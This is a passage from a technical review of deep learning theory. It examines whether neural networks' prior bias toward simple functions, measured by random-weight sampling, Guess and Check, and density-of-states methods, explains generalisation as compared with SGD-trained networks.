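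The evidence on MNIST is indirect. Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels on 10,000 training images with random ones and estimated P(S), the total prior volume of the functions that fit the resulting training set. P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, as it did on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. Simplicity bias predicts this drop because random labels are complex. But any prior that tends to give similar images the same label would also produce it, whether or not such labellings have short descriptions. The result shows that the prior strongly prefers real labels to random ones, which matters for generalisation, but it is weaker evidence that the prior does so because real labels are simpler.

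### Networks that lose the bias

According to Mingard and colleagues, Yang and Salman showed in 2019 that simplicity bias begins to disappear in deep tanh networks whose random weights are large enough. Each unit in a tanh network squashes its output smoothly into the range between −1 and 1. When the weights are small, different inputs produce increasingly similar activity with each layer, while large enough weights make even similar inputs less alike with each layer. Physicists call the second case the chaotic regime.

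The bias vanishes completely in the extreme case that Mingard and colleagues consider, where tanh networks are infinitely wide and deep and their weights have an unlimited spread. The outputs for any two different inputs are then uncorrelated, so the kernel matrix of the Gaussian process is diagonal. Each label is an independent fair coin flip, and every labelling of m inputs has probability 2^(−m), but such a network still obeys the theoretical limit.

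ReLU networks do not become chaotic in the same way. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so in a network without threshold terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number rescales the final output but does not change its sign. This is why the spread of the weights has so little effect in the seven-input ReLU experiments.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used this exception to test whether simplicity bias explains good generalisation in neural networks. Earlier studies had found both, but could not vary the bias enough to show this. The team used tanh networks with seven binary inputs, ten layers and 40 units per layer, and varied σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights, from 1 to 8. They estimated each prior from 10⁸ random draws. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs,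 using the modified SGD from the 2018 work, and tested them on the other 64. They did this 1,000 times for each target function, from different starting weights.

With σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. With σ_w = 8, randomly drawn functions were much more likely to be complex, and trained networks generalised significantly worse on simple targets. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

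Even the network with σ_w = 8 is strongly biased. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. For a ReLU network, the ranking formula puts the most common function about 4 × 10³⁶ times above the average. A factor of 10²⁵ may sound like plenty, but the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K with their complexity K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability at complexity K is

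$$P(K) \propto 2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When α is 0.9, a more complex function is still individually less likely, but a complexity level 100 bits higher has about 1,000 times the total probability. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat for σ_w = 1 and rose steeply for σ_w = 8.

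Trained networks showed the same difference. With 100 training inputs, all 10⁴ functions sampled from the network with σ_w = 1 had a Lempel-Ziv complexity of about 70 or less, while all 10⁴ from the network with σ_w = 8 had a complexity of about 70 or more. The team also predicted the complexity of the trained functions by multiplying P(K) by the chance that the most accurate functions of complexity K would fit the training data. These predictions matched the main trends for both networks.

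The experiment is stronger evidence for simplicity bias than a correlation between complexity and test error would be. It does not completely isolate the effect of the prior, because a larger σ_w also changes where SGD starts and how its gradients pass through the network. Mingard and colleagues partly address this in a comparison using squared-error loss, where they trained only the last layer of a very wide network to approximate the Gaussian process posterior. The results closely matched those of fully trained small networks, which makes it less plausible that the way SGD trains the hidden layers is the only explanation.

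Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns on images. They trained fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all ten classes. Test error increased with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, random ten-layer networks also had higher critical sample ratios at σ_w = 2 than at σ_w = 1. The advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank when the team corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels. They could not calculate the likelihoods for these larger tasks, so the link to the seven-input theory rests on the resemblance between the results.

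The 2023 preprint describes the simplicity bias as strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions, and the abstract of the 2025 article states that it "exactly counteracts" this growth. The measurements do not support "exactly". P(K) was nearly flat when K was Lempel-Ziv complexity, but that measure distorts the upper end of the scale, and a different one could give a sloped curve. The team also could not make the bias significantly stronger, so the experiment shows that weakening it does harm but not whether its usual strength is best.

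A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple too. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible targets. A network that beats chance on simple functions must therefore do worse than chance on some others. The targets in natural data seem to be simple. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, each with 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, along about 35. These estimates concern the images rather than the rule that labels them, so they are only suggestive.

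### Simple for which machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string depends on the choice of computer, so it isn't a neutral definition of simplicity. The invariance theorem guarantees that switching from one universal computer to another changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This constant hardly matters for very long strings. But a Boolean function on seven inputs is only 128 bits long, and the translation program could easily be longer than that. For any given string, one can also design a universal computer on which a very short program produces it.

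Mingard and colleagues discuss philosophical work that takes this objection further. Tom Sterkenburg argues that the choice of computer becomes irrelevant only with unlimited data, and that even then the usual defence of simplicity rests on an assumption about computability. Neth points out that the computable approximations people have to use in practice lack the guarantee of eventual agreement. These objections apply to simplicity as a universal guide to truth and don't contradict the measured finding that certain networks favour functions with low scores on certain complexity measures.

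The substitutes also have arbitrary features. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. With four-bit inputs in numerical order, the function that copies the last bit has a complexity of 12, and the function that copies the second bit, 0000111100001111, has a complexity of 16. A fully connected network with identically distributed random weights treats the two bits symmetrically, so the functions have exactly the same volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the effect of the ordering to be negligible if the ordering is simple. That is reasonable for large differences in complexity, but a difference of a few bits could come from the ordering rather than the functions.

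Parity is a useful test because it is simple by some definitions and complex by others. A person can state the rule in one sentence, and a very short program can compute it on a universal computer. But it has the highest possible average sensitivity, and Mingard and colleagues include it among their targets because researchers think it is hard for neural networks to learn. In their five-input experiments, networks trained on parity could do worse than chance on the inputs left out of training. A preference for insensitive functions would produce this result, because flipping any one bit of a string reverses its parity, so a network that gives an unseen string the same label as its neighbours will get it wrong.

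Parity contradicts the common shorthand that random networks are biased towards any function with a short description. It is consistent with the theoretical limit, which allows simple functions to have small volumes. The function 1001 repeated eight times is a small case of the same problem, since it checks whether two bits are equal, which is parity on two bits with the labels swapped. A single unit can copy one bit but cannot compare two, so the comparison needs several units, even though the compression algorithm gives copying and comparing the same score.

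Human judgements of simplicity can also mislead when a network finds a simpler rule than the one people intended. Mingard and colleagues mention shortcut learning, in which such a rule works on the training data but fails in more general settings. People may not notice the shortcut until it fails, because they were thinking about the intended rule rather than the one easiest for the network to express. A short description in English is therefore weak evidence that a function has a large volume. To compare two functions that both fit the training data, it is more reliable to estimate their volumes directly in the network concerned.

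## Sampling random weights until the training data fit

Drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data is the most direct way to see which fitting functions have large volumes in a finite network. Mingard and colleagues used this method, called Guess and Check, on seven binary inputs, and it avoids the objection about infinite width. Chiang and colleagues applied it to small image tasks in 2023 and reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. A year later, Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found that SGD does much better than Guess and Check when SGD starts from weights of a normal size.

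Both groups compared average test accuracy and did not count individual functions, so their experiments test the volume hypothesis more directly than the claim that SGD finds each function with a probability matching its posterior probability. A large gap in average accuracy would still be evidence against both claims.

### What each successful guess costs

Each success takes 1/P(S) draws on average. If a network's labels were independent coin flips, that would be 2ⁿ draws for n images from two classes, or about 65,000 for 16 images and billions for 32. With ten equally likely classes, 16 images would need 10¹⁶ draws. A useful comparison needs many successes, and finding 2,000 networks that fit 16 images would take about 130 million draws at the coin-flip rate. The experiments therefore use two classes and seldom more than 32 images.

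Networks with random weights tend to give similar images the same label, which makes a fit more likely when the two classes look different. They also tend to give every image the same label, which makes a fit less likely. Peleg and Hein note that on very small training sets, this second tendency can make a random network less likely to fit the data than coin flips.

In an appendix, they extend the comparison to 128 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guessing the labels by coin flip would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ tries, far more than any computer could make. Random networks did fit all 128 labels, which is good evidence that the architecture favours the correct labelling of these digits before any training. But zeros and sevens are easy to tell apart, and the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

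### Comparing networks at equal loss

Slides for a talk on Chiang, Ni and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the experimental design. The network was a LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. The weights were sampled uniformly between −1 and 1, and the training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit so few images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so fitting the training data did not guarantee good test accuracy.

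Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods only among networks with similar training loss. Raw loss is unsuitable for this comparison because once a ReLU network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights can push the loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing any predicted label. They therefore divided each layer's weights by their norm before computing the loss, then binned the networks by the result.

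Within a bin, random networks and SGD networks had very similar test accuracy on both datasets, and the random networks did much better than linear models. Accuracy improved with width. It also improved as the normalised loss fell, even though every network compared already fitted the training data.

This comparison depends heavily on the bins. According to the slides, "SGD would perform much much better" without them, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have a relatively high normalised loss. But Peleg and Hein, and most later work, state the volume hypothesis as a claim about all the networks that fit the training data. By Chiang and colleagues' own account, high-loss networks dominate that group and generalise worse than the ones SGD finds.

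The binned comparison supports a narrower claim, that SGD has little further advantage once its lower normalised loss is taken as given. This is still interesting because it would reduce the question of why SGD generalises to why it reaches low normalised loss. However, a preference for low normalised loss among solutions that fit the training data looks very much like an implicit bias of the optimiser. It resembles the preference for wide margins that Soudry and colleagues proved for logistic regression.

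When training sets were too large for pure guessing, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random changes near the best weights found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. According to the slides, these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, since neither method samples in proportion to volume. The results do make it less likely that generalisation depends on something specific to gradients, but a search that improves a network step by step could share some of SGD's bias.

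### Why the size of the weights matters to SGD alone

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD on eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7, found 2,000 more by Guess and Check, and tested them all on 2,008 images of the same digits. SGD ran for 60 epochs with two images per batch. With weights drawn from between −1 and 1, the two methods had similar average accuracy, 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of Guess and Check stayed about the same.

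The standard method, Kaiming initialisation, draws smaller weights for units with more inputs. Its uniform version usually draws weights between −√(6/m) and √(6/m) for a unit with m inputs. The units in the five successive layers of the full-size LeNet for MNIST have 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84 inputs. Drawing weights between −1 and 1 instead makes them about 2 to 6.5 times larger, depending on the layer. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so the network's outputs become about 1,100 times larger.

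This change does not affect Guess and Check, which uses only the network's predicted labels. Scaling up any layer of a ReLU network without biases leaves those labels the same. This LeNet has 228 biases, so the argument is not quite exact, but the random networks had similar measured accuracies under all four distributions that Peleg and Hein tried.

SGD responds to the size of the outputs through the loss. If the correct class leads by an amount z, the logistic loss and the size of its slope are

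$$\ell(z) = \log\left(1+e^{-z}\right), \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dz}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

When the lead is 0.1, the slope is 0.48, and SGD keeps adjusting the weights to increase the lead. Multiplying the outputs by 1,100 raises the same image's lead to 110 and reduces the slope to about 10⁻⁴⁸, so the image has practically no effect on training. SGD therefore nearly stops once every training image is on the correct side of the decision boundary, even if some are very close to it. Peleg and Hein observed this when they tracked the size of the gradients during training.

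They describe the 2023 comparison as one between random networks and SGD that was stopped too early. But stopping early is arguably legitimate. Mingard and colleagues did it deliberately, and their hypothesis is about the functions that SGD reaches when it first fits the data. SGD may resemble random sampling until it fits the data and differ from it only afterwards.

Peleg and Hein also examined networks trained by SGD from a Kaiming initialisation after one epoch, when their normalised losses were still comparable to those of the randomly sampled networks. The SGD networks were already more accurate, both on average and at equal normalised loss, so at least some of SGD's advantage arises before the long period of further training.

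In the other, they started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had found with Kaiming weights. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet SGD improved nearly all of them and raised their mean test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. Mingard and colleagues' stopping rule would have ended training after one epoch, which might have changed the networks little. The improvement must come from what SGD does after it fits the labels, which includes pushing the decision boundary away from the training images.

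These results show that, on this task, SGD finds networks in a small part of the volume that fits the data. The difference between mean errors of 3.7% and 17.2% is too large to dismiss as a second-order effect. But the training set had only 16 images. Mingard and colleagues also found the loosest agreement on their smallest training set, and Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict between published results to the amount of training data.

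### Two ways to normalise the loss

Comparing networks at equal loss also requires choosing a normalisation, and the choice affects the conclusion. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (for each layer, the square root of the sum of its squared weights). This removes the effect of scaling and works well enough for networks of the same shape.

Normalising by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is misleading when comparing networks of different widths. A layer that passes on its k inputs unchanged has k weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its Frobenius norm is √k, although it doesn't stretch its input at any width. For three such layers, the product of the norms is 8 when k is 4 and 64 when k is 16. The wider network would therefore have a normalised output eight times smaller, and so a worse normalised loss, even though both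 networks pass on their inputs unchanged.

Peleg and Hein instead divide by how steeply the output can change as the input changes:

$$\tilde{\rho}(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_{z} \lVert \nabla_x\, g(z) \rVert_2}$$

Here g(x) is the lead of one class over the other, and the maximum runs over the training and test images z. If the output never changed more steeply than this maximum anywhere, the size of ρ̃(x) would be a lower limit on the distance from x to the decision boundary. The limit isn't guaranteed, because the output could be steeper between the images, but the measure depends on what the network computes and not on how many weights it uses.

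In the same random networks, test accuracy rises with width at a fixed value of the first measure but falls with width at a fixed value of the second. The first result led Chiang and colleagues to conclude that wider networks have a larger volume of good solutions. Averaged over all the random networks, test accuracy hardly changes with width.

The reversal is possible because widening a network shifts the whole distribution of normalised losses. A fixed bin might contain typical networks at one width and unusually poor ones at another, so accuracy within the bin could change simply because different networks fall into it. With standard initialisation, Peleg and Hein found that the losses of SGD and random networks overlapped too little to allow much comparison. They base their main conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no normalisation. This seems the right choice for a hypothesis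 about all the networks that fit.

### Width helps SGD, and depth hurts both

Changing the architecture is another way to separate bias due to the architecture from bias due to training. If the change affects random networks and SGD-trained networks in the same way, the architecture is the likely cause, but if it affects only the SGD-trained networks, something in the training must be responsible.

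Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST, and ran similar tests on a fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each training-set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the data with each method, and repeated this with four sets of images. SGD's accuracy improved with width in every case. The random networks' accuracy and their probability of fitting the training data stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement in accuracy for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10.

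This is fairly strong evidence that width helps through the optimiser. The accuracy of random networks barely depended on width over this range, so replacing a finite network's posterior with that of an infinitely wide one would probably not have closed the gap on these tasks. Training set size and the stopping rule are more likely reasons why these results disagree with the earlier study, which found that SGD and infinitely wide models agreed.

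When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it still fitted them all and its test accuracy was much higher. That network therefore also has weights that generalise well, but SGD does not find them when it trains on only a few images.

To test depth, Peleg and Hein started with a five-layer LeNet at a third of its normal width and repeatedly removed the largest layer, which took it from 4,753 parameters to 198 on MNIST. Random networks generalised worse the deeper they were. SGD could compensate for the extra layers on easy pairs of digits such as 0 and 7, where its networks' generalisation stayed level, but on harder pairs such as 3 and 5 it worsened with depth, much as it did for the random networks. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture and do not claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

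Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data by chance, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they express more complex functions. But deeper networks could instead be expressing simpler functions that cannot fit the data. In very wide networks at least, extra ReLU layers strengthen the bias towards giving most inputs the same label, and a network that labels nearly everything 0 is simple but cannot fit a training set that is half sevens. Measuring how evenly the random networks divide the images would help to tell the two explanations apart.

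### How many examples random sampling needs

Guess and Check has a theoretical guarantee that does not depend on the number of weights. Pakman and colleagues trace it to 2024 work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. Let p be the probability that a single random draw expresses the target function, which labels every possible input correctly. Because the target fits any training set, Guess and Check needs at most 1/p draws on average. In effect, the method chooses from a list of about 1/p functions, and in classical learning theory the number of examples needed to choose well from a finite list grows only with the logarithm of its length.

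A short calculation gives the exact numbers. Call a function bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of new inputs. A bad function labels n independent training examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Averaged over possible training sets, the share of random draws that are bad and still fit is therefore also below e^(−εn). The share of draws that fit is always at least p, because it includes the target. Guess and Check picks at random among the draws that fit, so

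$$\Pr(\text{bad function}) \le \frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}$$

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and that we want an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, so ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then ln(1/p) is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and their sum divided by 0.05 is about 1,480 examples. This number doesn't depend on how many weights the network has, as long as p stays the same. But Guess and Check could take up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ draws, or about 40 trillion years at a billion draws per second. The number of examples depends on the logarithm of 1/p, while the running time depends on 1/p itself, so guessing can be infeasible even when a target can in principle be learned from few examples.

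The formula cannot explain the accuracies measured on 16 images. Even if every random draw expressed the target, it would guarantee only an error below 29% with 99% confidence, and for p = 2⁻¹⁶ the limit is 98%. It also assumes noiseless labels and a target that the network can express. The guarantee is for random sampling, so it applies to SGD only if SGD samples in roughly the same way.

The average number of draws never exceeds 1/p, so it should stop rising once the training set is large enough, if p is not too small. In the image experiments it kept rising until sampling became impractical. For the functions that classify digits or photographs correctly, p must be far too small to detect by sampling, and has to be estimated some other way.

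### Small networks inside large ones

Buzaglo and colleagues get a lower bound on p by assuming that a much smaller network could compute the target. Many settings of a large network's weights compute the same function as the small network, because most of the weights can take any value if the units they feed into have no effect on later layers.

Suppose each weight in a layer between two groups of 100 units is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the layer to copy part of a small network with five units per layer, each of five upper units needs the correct weights from the five copied units below and zeros from the other 95, which fixes 500 weights. The remaining 9,500 lead into units that the copy does not use, so they can take any value. This layer therefore contributes 500 × ln 3, or about 549, to ln(1/p), which adds about 11,000 to the number of examples at ε = 0.05. If the target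 required particular values for all 10,000 weights, the layer would add about 220,000.

Doubling the width of the large network to 200 units doubles the number of fixed weights to 1,000 but quadruples the total to 40,000. The guarantee therefore weakens as width grows, but more slowly than it would if it depended on the total number of weights. Accuracy need not fall with width, because the guarantee is only an upper limit on the error.

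The counting depends on the weights taking a limited set of values. With continuous weights, the chance of drawing 500 exact zeros is nil. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the argument to continuous weights by showing that the copied network still computes nearly the same function when each of its weights moves within a small range. They study a sampler that picks uniformly among all weight settings, within fixed bounds, whose outputs match the training targets to within a small tolerance. If a network of width w and depth d can approximate the target, then, apart from logarithms and terms for the number of inputs and outputs, the probability of a wrong prediction on new data is at most of the order

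$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

where W and D are the width and depth of the large network.

This result shows that the effect is real in principle for deep ReLU networks, but it is too loose to explain the experiments. For the MNIST network of Mingard and colleagues, W is 1,024, D is 2 and n is 10,000. Even if a network with two layers of ten units could do the task, the expression would come to about 4, which is useless as a limit on a probability because it is above 1. Reducing it to 0.04 would take around a million images, not counting the omitted factors.

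Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, which earlier arguments of this kind could handle only for more restricted networks. Their proof adds units to the small network that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted example, so the network fits the wrong label there and remains correct almost everywhere else. However, if a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error is of the order of that fraction multiplied by W. With 20% label noise and 1,024 units, the limit is far above 1, so it can't be used to judge whether the posterior or SGD behaved oddly in the noisy MNIST experiment.

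### Matrix factorisation, where width hurts and depth helps

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), by Alexander and colleagues, proves that in one simple setting, matrix factorisation, Guess and Check generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The network here is a product of matrices, with or without a non-linear activation between them. The usual task is to recover a low-rank matrix, whose rows are combinations of only a few underlying patterns, from incomplete measurements. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first standard setting in which anyone has proved Guess and Check inferior to gradient descent.

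A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how both effects can arise. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second row begins with 3. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other and the missing entry must be 6.

Now suppose a linear network with one hidden layer of k units and random Gaussian weights produces the matrix. Each entry is a sum of k products, one for each hidden unit, divided by √k. With a single hidden unit, every matrix the network can produce has rank one, so any draw that closely matches the three known entries will also have a fourth entry close to 6. As k grows, the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables. In that limit, the known entries carry no information about the missing one, and Guess and Check would draw it from a Gaussian centred on zero.

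Depth has the opposite effect. A two-by-two matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and it is close to rank one if the smallest stretch is tiny compared with the largest. In a long product of random Gaussian matrices of this size, each additional factor typically halves the ratio of the smallest stretch to the largest. After ten factors the ratio is around one in a thousand, so nearly all random products are close to rank one and the missing entry will again be close to 6.

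Gradient descent does well on such problems for a different reason. Earlier work cited by Madhow and Wang shows that gradient methods with certain loss functions tend to select low-rank solutions, even when the network can express higher-rank ones. SGD can therefore supply the bias toward low rank that wide random networks have lost.

| | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
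|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, images at equal normalised loss | improves accuracy | |
| Peleg and Hein, images, average accuracy | little change | lowers accuracy |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | worsens generalisation | improves generalisation |

The theorems are consistent with the image experiments because different biases help on the two kinds of task. Wide random classifiers still tend to give similar images the same label, so the training labels remain informative about new images at any width. Matrix entries have no such similarity for a wide linear network to use. Depth helps in matrix factorisation because products of many matrices tend to have low rank, as the target does. In a ReLU classifier, depth may instead create a bias towards giving every input the same label, which is little help in telling two equally common digits apart.

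The effect of depth on image tasks could still change with more data. Peleg and Hein point out that deep networks trained by SGD generalise well when data are plentiful, and they speculate that deep random networks would too. Guess and Check cannot test this, because fitting such a large training set even once would take too many draws.

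## Counting fitting networks by their test accuracy

Guess and Check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen images, far fewer than the 10,000 on which Mingard and colleagues found SGD close to the posterior. A method from statistical physics avoids this limit by estimating how much of weight space gives each level of accuracy, without waiting for a random draw to fit the data. Two groups have used it to compare typical fitting networks with trained ones. One found that the typical networks usually generalise better, and the other found that they generalise worse, though the gap shrinks with more training data.

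### The density of states

In physics, the density of states is the number of ways a system can have a given energy. For a neural network, Pakman and colleagues define g(A, Q) as the volume of weight space in which the network has training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If each of N weights is either −1 or +1, this volume is a count, and

$$\sum_{A,Q} g(A,Q) = 2^N$$

Setting A to 100% leaves only the fitting networks. Their number usually peaks sharply at some test accuracy Q*, so Guess and Check would nearly always return a network with test accuracy close to Q*. The volume hypothesis predicts that Q* is about equal to the test accuracy of trained networks.

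This approach groups together all functions that make the same number of test errors, so it cannot show whether SGD finds each function in proportion to its volume. But it works even if no function appears twice, and the test set can contain 10,000 images instead of 100.

Checking every weight setting is infeasible even for tiny networks. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) point out that 100 binary weights have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, which would take more than 10¹³ years to check at one per nanosecond. Drawing settings at random doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all of them give the most common accuracies, which are far too low to fit the training data.

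### A random walk that levels its own visits

Wang and Landau proposed a way round this in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (2001). Their algorithm walks through the possible states in small steps and keeps a running estimate of g. It works as follows for a network with binary weights.

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of accuracies, and start from any setting of the weights.
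2. Propose a small change, such as flipping a few weights, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. A move to a pair with a lower estimate always goes through, and a move to a pair with a higher one often fails.
4. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and add one to a tally of visits to that pair. If the change was rejected, the old pair gets the update.
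5. When the tally is nearly flat, with no pair below about 80% of the average, clear it, replace f by its square root and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

If the estimates stopped changing, the walk would spend time at each pair of accuracies in proportion to the true g divided by the estimated g. A pair whose estimate is too low therefore gets too many visits, and each visit raises the estimate. Visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true values. The large early value of f produces rough estimates quickly, and the smaller values refine them.

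The method reaches rare networks because its corrections multiply. If one level of accuracy has 10⁴³⁴ times as many networks as the next, plain sampling would need about 10⁴³⁴ draws to find one network at the rarer level. With f equal to e, about a thousand extra visits to the common level raise its estimate by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³⁴, and the walk then favours neither level. The walk still has to find a path between them, so it changes only a few weights at a time.

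The result gives ratios between volumes, which is enough to locate Q*. Wang and Landau tested their method on a 32 × 32 grid of magnets that each point up or down, which has 2¹⁰²⁴ states and a known answer, and found an average error of 0.035% in the logarithm of g. Networks have no known answer to check against. A flat tally shows only that the walk has covered the accuracies it was allowed to visit, and the walk may still have missed some of the weight settings that produce them.

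The walk's steps also depend on the test labels, so it can measure volumes but could not serve as a training method. Mele and colleagues applied it to binary networks but counted only training errors, so their results are not evidence about generalisation.

### Typical networks that beat trained ones

Zhang (2022) made the earliest of these comparisons on a toy problem, in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units and were trained on 40 points to tell apart two arms of a spiral. Across eight combinations of network size and training time, networks trained with Adam averaged 71% to 78% accuracy on test points, while typical networks with the same training loss scored 83% to 87%.

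Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the comparison to real data. Entropy here means Boltzmann entropy, the logarithm of the volume, and the "high-entropy" networks are the typical ones. For the larger networks, they stopped changing one weight at a time and used molecular dynamics, which moves all the weights at once, much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does. Molecular dynamics needs quantities that change smoothly, so they used a smoothed version of test accuracy, which stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the true accuracy after the early part of the run.

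| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, two classes | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | much more accurate |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | lower test error |
| MNIST, ten digits | 250 | 362 | about 76% accurate, against 68% |
| CIFAR-10, deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | clearly more accurate |
| Electrical properties of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | equal or slightly better |

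The MNIST figures are for networks with a training loss of about 0.04. Yang and colleagues checked the 76% figure with an ordinary molecular-dynamics simulation at low temperature, which should settle at the typical accuracy if it runs long enough. Test accuracy climbed slowly towards 76%. It rose even among steps with a loss between 0.040 and 0.041, so a falling loss doesn't explain the rise.

These results support the volume hypothesis, because good solutions take up most of the space at low training loss. They are also evidence against the claim that SGD samples from the posterior. If it did, trained networks would be typical of the posterior, and 68% would be close to 76%. Zhang reached the same conclusion in 2022, describing trained networks as out of equilibrium.

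The typical networks' advantage over networks trained with Adam shrank as width increased. Yang and colleagues fitted a smooth spiral pattern from 250 points using networks with two hidden layers of 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 units, and the advantage was gone at 1,000 units. They used Adam because SGD did much worse. The house-price, digit and polymer tasks showed a similar trend, and the finding still appears in the abstract of the 2026 journal version in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

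At 1,000 units the typical network still does as well as the trained one, so the loss of its advantage does not count against the volume hypothesis. Equal performance is closer to what Mingard and colleagues would expect, because training and random sampling can agree only if they perform alike. Zhang's spiral networks behaved more like the matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, with typical accuracy rising with depth and falling with width.

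Typical and trained networks can differ even when their test accuracy is equal. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on addition modulo 67, in which sums wrap round to zero at 67. One came from the sampler and the other from the optimiser AdamW, and both had perfect test accuracy. Both then learned 500 extra examples with random labels while continuing to train on the original ones. The AdamW network's accuracy on the original test fell to about 75%, and the sampled network's fell to about 95%.

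The training and test sets together covered every possible sum, so the two networks had expressed the same function. Prior volume therefore cannot explain the difference between them, which must come from where each sat within that function's region of weight space. However, the comparison used only one starting network of each kind, and the sampled one had the higher training loss.

### Binary networks with up to 600 images

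Yang and colleagues had found that typical networks performed very well, but typical networks had performed very poorly in Guess and Check experiments on 16 to 32 images. Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explained the difference, and tested intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

Every weight was −1 or +1. The base network had one convolutional layer, one hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. A deeper version added a second convolutional layer, and a wider version had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

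Each proposed step flipped between three and nine weights and required a new pass through all 10,000 test images. To save time, the walk covered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a range about ten points wide, chosen by trial and error to include the peak. Four or six walkers explored overlapping parts of this range and sometimes exchanged networks, a technique called replica exchange. The longest run took 645 hours, with 969 million steps per walker.

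Gradient methods cannot adjust a weight that has only two values, so Pakman and colleagues trained their networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous copy of each weight, rounds it to −1 or +1 when computing the output, and applies the gradient to the copy. They ran it with Adam, once using the whole training set at every step (full-batch gradient descent) and once using small batches, which they call SGD. Each cell below gives test accuracy in per cent for random sampling, full-batch gradient descent and SGD, in that order.

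| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
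| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

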